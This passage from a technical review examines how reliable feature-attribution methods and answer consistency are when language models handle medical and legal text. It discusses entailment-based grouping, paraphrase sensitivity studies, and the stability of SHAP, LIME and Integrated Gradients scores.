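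$$\tfrac12(0.81-0.50)+\tfrac12(0.50-0)\approx0.41$$

The two scores add up to 0.81, whereas leave-one-out would give each phrase 0.50. Lee and colleagues report that ShaQ could locate unclear statements in medical dialogues from the MediTOD dataset. A doctor could use such scores to decide what to ask the patient next. The scores would not show why the model gave a particular answer, and a perfectly clear "no" in a record would get no score, even if the answer depended heavily on it.

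Any method of this kind depends on how well it groups answers. Two-way entailment can separate answers that most people would group together, such as two accurate descriptions of heating ice that present the information in a different order (*Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, 2024). That paper's alternative, cosine similarity, has trouble with negation. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared groups made by an entailment classifier, a language model and embeddings with a person's groups, and none of the three was clearly best.

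*Calibrated?* (2026) describes using GPT-5-mini to group medical answers. The model is told to group answers that share a diagnosis, a drug or drug class, or a plan, and to ignore differences in detail. This allows for paraphrase, but answers that recommend 5 mg and 50 mg of the same drug could end up in one group. The researchers checked only 50 groups by hand.

### Cost, length and specialist language

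Entailment classifiers are small, but an attribution program has to run them often. For a list of ten symptoms, sampling ten answers per coalition would take 10,240 calls to the language model, and comparing each answer with the reference in both directions would take another 20,480 classifier runs.

Long texts are a bigger problem. The entailment-based detector in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for finding false statements, cuts its input off at 512 tokens (roughly 400 words). If a discharge note is longer than that and the ibuprofen instruction is at the end, the instruction never reaches the classifier and looks like an omission.

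Luo and colleagues avoid the cut-off by dividing a long text into overlapping windows and keeping the highest score from any window. They also use the two-class formula, and the combination creates a new error. Suppose five windows all fail to mention ibuprofen and score 0.12, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.88. The highest is 0.88, so the text seems to contain the instruction. The three-class probability would stay near 0 in every window. With the two-class formula, a longer text has more chances of a high score because it has more windows.

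Luo and colleagues also warn that general-purpose classifiers often lack the knowledge to separate a contradiction from a neutral addition in medical or legal text. For example, a classifier may not connect "no anticoagulants" with "continue apixaban" unless it has learned that apixaban is an anticoagulant. A stronger model may help. Replacing the classifier with GPT-5 improved the correlation for biographies from −0.708 to −0.735, but Luo and colleagues do not report separate results for medical or legal text. Before relying on a classifier, a hospital could test it on pairs of its own notes in which clinicians have marked each statement as repeated, missing or reversed.

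## Rewording the input: do the same words still come out on top?

An attribution should credit the same facts however a doctor or a lawyer words the prompt. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can have three outcomes:

- The model gives the same answer, and the attributions match.
- The model gives the same answer, but the attributions differ.
- The model gives a different answer.

Matching attributions are a good sign, but both can contain the same error. For example, a value function that gives too little weight to "no" in one wording will probably do the same in the other. When the answer changes, the two attributions explain different generated texts, so there is no reason to expect them to match. The result is hardest to interpret when the answer stays the same but the attributions differ, because the difference could come from either the method or the model.

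### Matching facts instead of words

Comparing attributions word by word fails when the words have changed. Suppose one doctor writes "high temperature and shortness of breath for three days, no chest pain" and another writes "fever and dyspnoea for three days, denies chest pain". The two notes share "three days" and "chest pain" but use different words for the two main symptoms.

Adding up the word scores within a phrase can still give different totals for different wordings of the same fact. Suppose a model names malaria exactly when the prompt contains "trip" and either "fever" or both "high" and "temperature". If the prompt says "high temperature", each of the three words has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the phrase gets 2/3. If it says "fever" instead, "fever" and "trip" get 1/2 each. The model used the same two facts in the same way, but the credit for the temperature fell from 2/3 to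 1/2 because the new wording has fewer words. Treating "high temperature" as a single feature before computing any scores fixes this, because the phrase then gets 1/2 as well.

Negated findings also need to be matched as whole phrases, because "no fever" can become "afebrile", which has no separate word to match with "no". Some words, such as "my doctor says" at the start of a question, have no counterpart. A program can leave these out of the comparison, but it should report how much attribution they received.

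Once the features match, the usual measures apply. The scores in this example are invented:

| Fact | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| High temperature / fever | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Shortness of breath / dyspnoea | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| No chest pain / denies chest pain | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Three days | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The cosine similarity of the two columns is 0.91 and the rank correlation is 0.80. Both columns have the same top two facts, but the highest-ranked fact differs. If a study reports only one of these measures, the same result can look stable or unstable depending on which one it reports.

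### Checking the answer first

Before comparing attributions, it makes sense to check whether the answer survives rewording. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, define a simple measure for this, called paraphrase consistency. A program writes $k$ paraphrases of a prompt $x$, and the model answers each one, always choosing the most likely next token. With $a_i$ for the answer to paraphrase $i$, the measure is the share of answers that match the most common one:

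$$\text{PC@}k(x)=\frac{\max_a\,|\{i : a_i=a\}|}{k}$$

If seven of ten paraphrases lead to hepatitis and three to gallstones, the consistency is 0.7. For attribution, the share of paraphrases that match the reference answer is more useful. If the doctor's own wording led to gallstones, that share is 0.3, and the attribution explains an answer that most of the paraphrases did not produce.

The formula counts two answers as equal only if they are identical, so longer answers first need to be grouped by meaning. This grouping has all the weaknesses that LexFlip found in tests of whether two texts mean the same thing.

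A consistent answer can also be wrong. Flouro and Chadwick, who work for a company that makes models smaller, asked a very small model to name the largest planet and got answers including Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, with a consistency of 0.20. After they removed about a third of the model's parameters, six of its ten answers were the sun, which raised the consistency to 0.60. They also suggest minimum consistency scores for different levels of risk, such as 0.9 for safety components, but give no evidence for those numbers.

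### Medical questions

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested how the wording of a medical question affects a language model's answer when the evidence stays the same. They gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked 6,614 pairs of questions about the treatments, in a positive or a negative form, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each answer described the outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain compared with a placebo or standard care.

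When the researchers asked the same positive question twice, the two answers agreed 76.2% of the time. When they asked a positive and a negative version of the question, the answers agreed 72.0% of the time. The change of form therefore accounts for about four percentage points of disagreement, and the rest occurs even when the question stays the same. In conversations of several turns, where the user kept pressing the same view, the gap grew to almost eight points (78.4% against 70.7%).

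The embedding similarity of the paired answers fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, depending on the model. This fits the earlier evidence that embeddings miss reversed conclusions, but doesn't prove that they do. If only four more pairs in a hundred disagree, the average similarity will hardly change, even with a measure that detects every reversal.

Yun and colleagues also simplified some of the questions, for example by changing "uterine carcinosarcoma" to "womb cancer". They found that positive or negative wording had about the same effect in technical and plain language. They did not report whether a technical question and its plain version got the same answer, which the doctors in the example would need to know.

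Paraphrasing a question can change a system's answers without changing its overall accuracy. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports on four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy, yet it changed 8–23% of the answers. If ten answers in a hundred go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same although a fifth of the answers have changed.

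*PSF-Med* (2026), another study of medical images, found larger differences between kinds of paraphrase than between most models. Changing "Is there X?" to "Can X be identified?" often changed the answer. That result is open to some doubt because a careful reader could answer the two questions differently when a finding is present but hard to see.

Changing the instructions can also alter a model's decisions with little effect on how well it separates high-risk from low-risk cases. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to estimate the risk of death for 435 intensive-care patients using four styles of prompt. Some included example cases or asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the prompts were not paraphrases of one another. All four separated the patients who died from those who survived about equally well (AUROC of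 0.86 to 0.87). But with a cut-off of 50% risk, one style correctly classified 38% of the survivors and another 67%.

### Legal questions

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough recent test for law. Some US judges have asked language models what a word ordinarily means, in one case to decide whether "landscaping" in a contractor's insurance policy covered installing an in-ground trampoline. The researchers asked 15 models about each of 138 invented insurance disputes in nine ways, such as "Is John covered by the insurance, yes or no?", "no or yes?" and "Do you disagree that John is covered?" They converted every reply into "covered" or "not covered".

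Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute gave the same result for all nine questions. The number is so low partly because some models were very small or had no training in following instructions, and several gave the same reply to almost everything. A model that always answered "yes", or "A" when given options, would be counted as answering "covered" for five questions and "not covered" for the other four. One small Llama model had this five-to-four split on 129 of the 138 disputes.

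GPT-4 did much better, giving the same result on at least eight of the nine questions for about half of the disputes. Its average paraphrase consistency comes to 0.82, although the lowest possible value is 0.56, since there are nine questions and only two possible results. Several of the questions are also hard for people, such as whether one disagrees with the statement that John is not covered. The study doesn't report how consistent people would be across the nine questions. Models newer than GPT-4 may well be more consistent.

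The results still matter to lawyers because, as Purushothama and colleagues point out, someone with an interest in the outcome could keep rewording a question until the model gives the answer they want. Even a perfectly faithful attribution for the final wording would not reveal the earlier attempts.

### A stability score for film reviews

These studies measured answers, but Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attributions in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*. They used SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, to explain how BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative. They then replaced words with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, with a 20% probability for each replacement, and repeated the analysis.

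Their Explanation Stability Score is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP scores of two reviews with the same label. With $\phi(x)$ for the list of scores for review $x$ and $N$ for the number of pairs:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos\bigl(\phi(x_1^{(j)}),\,\phi(x_2^{(j)})\bigr)$$

On the test reviews, the score fell from 0.1097 to 0.0945 after paraphrasing, with a p-value of 0.021. The drop is probably real, since the score also fell in the other 11 comparisons, which covered three models and two sets of reviews. But it is small, at 14% of the original score and less than 2% of the distance from 0 to 1. The choice of model made a far larger difference. On the same unaltered reviews, the score was 0.1995 for RoBERTa and 0.0061 for DistilBERT.

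A bigger problem is that the score compares different reviews with each other rather than each review with its own paraphrase. "A charming film" and "I loved the acting" are both positive, but they share no words, so their attributions should differ. That would explain why the score was close to 0 before any rewording. The paper doesn't say how it lines up the words of two reviews. If it compares them by position, a useless method that gave every word the same score would look much more stable than SHAP.

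The attributions were also a poor guide to the model's behavior, since masking the five highest-scoring words lowered BERT's confidence by only two percentage points on average. The study shows that synonyms changed SHAP's output slightly, but it doesn't show whether the same words kept the highest scores. A better test would compare the scores for each review with those for its own paraphrase, and also run SHAP twice on the unchanged review to measure how much the scores vary without rewording.

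*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) addresses this question more directly for generated text. It introduces RISE, a method that aims to avoid splitting credit between repeated pieces of information. When the researchers paraphrased the prompts, the rank correlation between the old and new scores averaged 0.69, and the overlap of the top five features averaged 0.86. The top five were therefore more stable than the full ranking. The overlap is less impressive if the prompts had few features, because two random rankings of eight features would share about three of their top five.

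Dehghani and colleagues found less overlap when they tested gSMILE by adding one irrelevant token. They used different models and prompts, so this doesn't show that RISE is more stable.

### Trivial words and conflicting methods in clinical text

Clinical studies give reasons to doubt an attribution even when the text hasn't been reworded. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on discharge summaries from 467 patients with kidney stones to predict whether a patient's hospital stay was longer than the median, and used LIME to score the words.

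In 20 of the summaries, removing the top one or two words usually lowered the model's confidence sharply, but removing more than three or four had little further effect. A paraphrase that only changed the ranking of the fifth to tenth words would therefore be no cause for concern.

Many of the highest-scoring words looked trivial, including "and", "Your", numbers and underscores. After the researchers filtered these out, the list contained more medical terms, such as "blood" and "cystoscopy". But the filter also removed "no", so it can hide the influence of a negation, as ConceptX can.

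They also wrote a short note about a patient with chest pain and had LIME mask random words in it. Of the 500 masked versions, 86 still got a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. Without the probability for the intact note, it is hard to say whether these probabilities are too high. The model was also trained only on data from kidney-stone patients, so even the intact note was unlike its training data. Miok and colleagues list instability between runs as another weakness of LIME, which picks the words to mask at random. The concern is reasonable, but they did not repeat the runs to measure it.

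Different methods can also disagree about the same text. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, studied a model that detects dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture of a kitchen. They used Integrated Gradients to list the ten words that pointed most strongly towards dementia and the ten that pointed most strongly away from it, then scored the same transcripts with SHAP. The two methods agreed on the direction of 11 of the 20 words, and the rank correlation was 0.362.

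Tossing a coin for each word would produce 10 matches on average. With only 20 words, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation at least this far from zero about 12% of the time. The methods highlighted similar kinds of words, such as objects in the picture and fillers like "well", but they provide almost no evidence about which way a particular word pushed the prediction.

Some of the disagreement may come from the model's training. The Integrated Gradients scores are averages over five versions of the model, trained with different random seeds, while the SHAP scores come from only one. "Cookies" averaged 0.11 towards dementia, with a standard deviation of 0.19 between versions, so it may have counted towards dementia in some versions and against it in others.

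The Integrated Gradients scores also did poorly on a removal test. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde masked the top 20% of the words that supposedly pointed towards dementia, then restored them. Restoring the words should have raised the predicted probability of dementia, but it lowered it by 0.035. For a simpler version of BERT, the probability rose by 0.081. The dementia model was slightly more accurate than the simpler one (83% against 81%), so a more accurate model does not necessarily have more faithful attributions.

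### What carries over to generated text

The models for film reviews, hospital stays and dementia are all classifiers. Their weaknesses in attribution probably carry over to generated text, since the same methods score the words. The figures do not carry over, so an overlap or correlation measured on film reviews is weak evidence about attribution in a discharge summary.

When a user rewords the prompt, the model may also reword its answer. If each prompt has its own reference answer, the attributions may then differ because they explain different sentences. A program can avoid this by using one reference answer for both prompts, or a narrower value function, such as whether the answer recommends a blood thinner.

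No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have reworded clinical or legal prompts for a text-generating model, matched the facts across the two versions, and compared their attributions.

### When a changed attribution is correct

An attribution that changes when the input is reworded can still be correct, because the model received different words. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) makes this argument against tests that reword a text until the attribution changes but the predicted label doesn't. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) describes such a test, which searches for the rewording that changes the attribution most. A classifier with two labels can reach the same label in many ways, so an unchanged label is weak evidence that the model still relies on the same words, and if it relies on different ones, a faithful attribution has to change.

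The argument is sound, but it could excuse any unstable method. One compromise is to compare the change in attribution with the size of the change in the text, as *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) proposes. With $A$ for the attribution, $d$ for the distance between two attributions and $d_s$ for the distance between two texts, a simple version is

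$$k=\frac{d\bigl(A(\tilde s),A(s)\bigr)}{d_s(\tilde s,s)}$$

A large $k$ means that a small edit to $s$ changed the attribution a lot. But $k$ is a poor measure of stability if the distance between the texts is measured with embeddings. In the medical embedding model that Spaanderman and colleagues tested, adding "no" to "evidence of tumour" changes the embedding by 0.04, while replacing "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction" changes it by 0.12. If the attribution changed by 0.3 in both cases, $k$ would be 7.5 for the negation and 2.5 for the synonym. The method would look three times as unstable for the negation, even though the negation reverses the finding and the synonym preserves the meaning.

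Removing facts from the input is a more direct test of whether the model relied on different facts. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from both versions of a note, but "high temperature" ranks highest in one and "dyspnoea" in the other. The doctor can remove the temperature from both notes, then the breathing problem from both, and have the model generate several answers each time. If removing the temperature changes the diagnosis only in the first note, and removing the breathing problem changes it only in the second, the model relied on different facts. If the removals have the same effect in both notes, the attribution method probably caused the difference. This test is most useful for gradients, attention and sampled Shapley values. Leave-one-out scores already come from removing one feature at a time, so for them the test mainly shows whether the difference was due to chance.

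Even if both attributions are correct, each explains the model's diagnosis for only one wording of the note. A doctor who sees only the first would not know that the diagnosis can depend on a different symptom when a colleague types "fever" instead of "high temperature".
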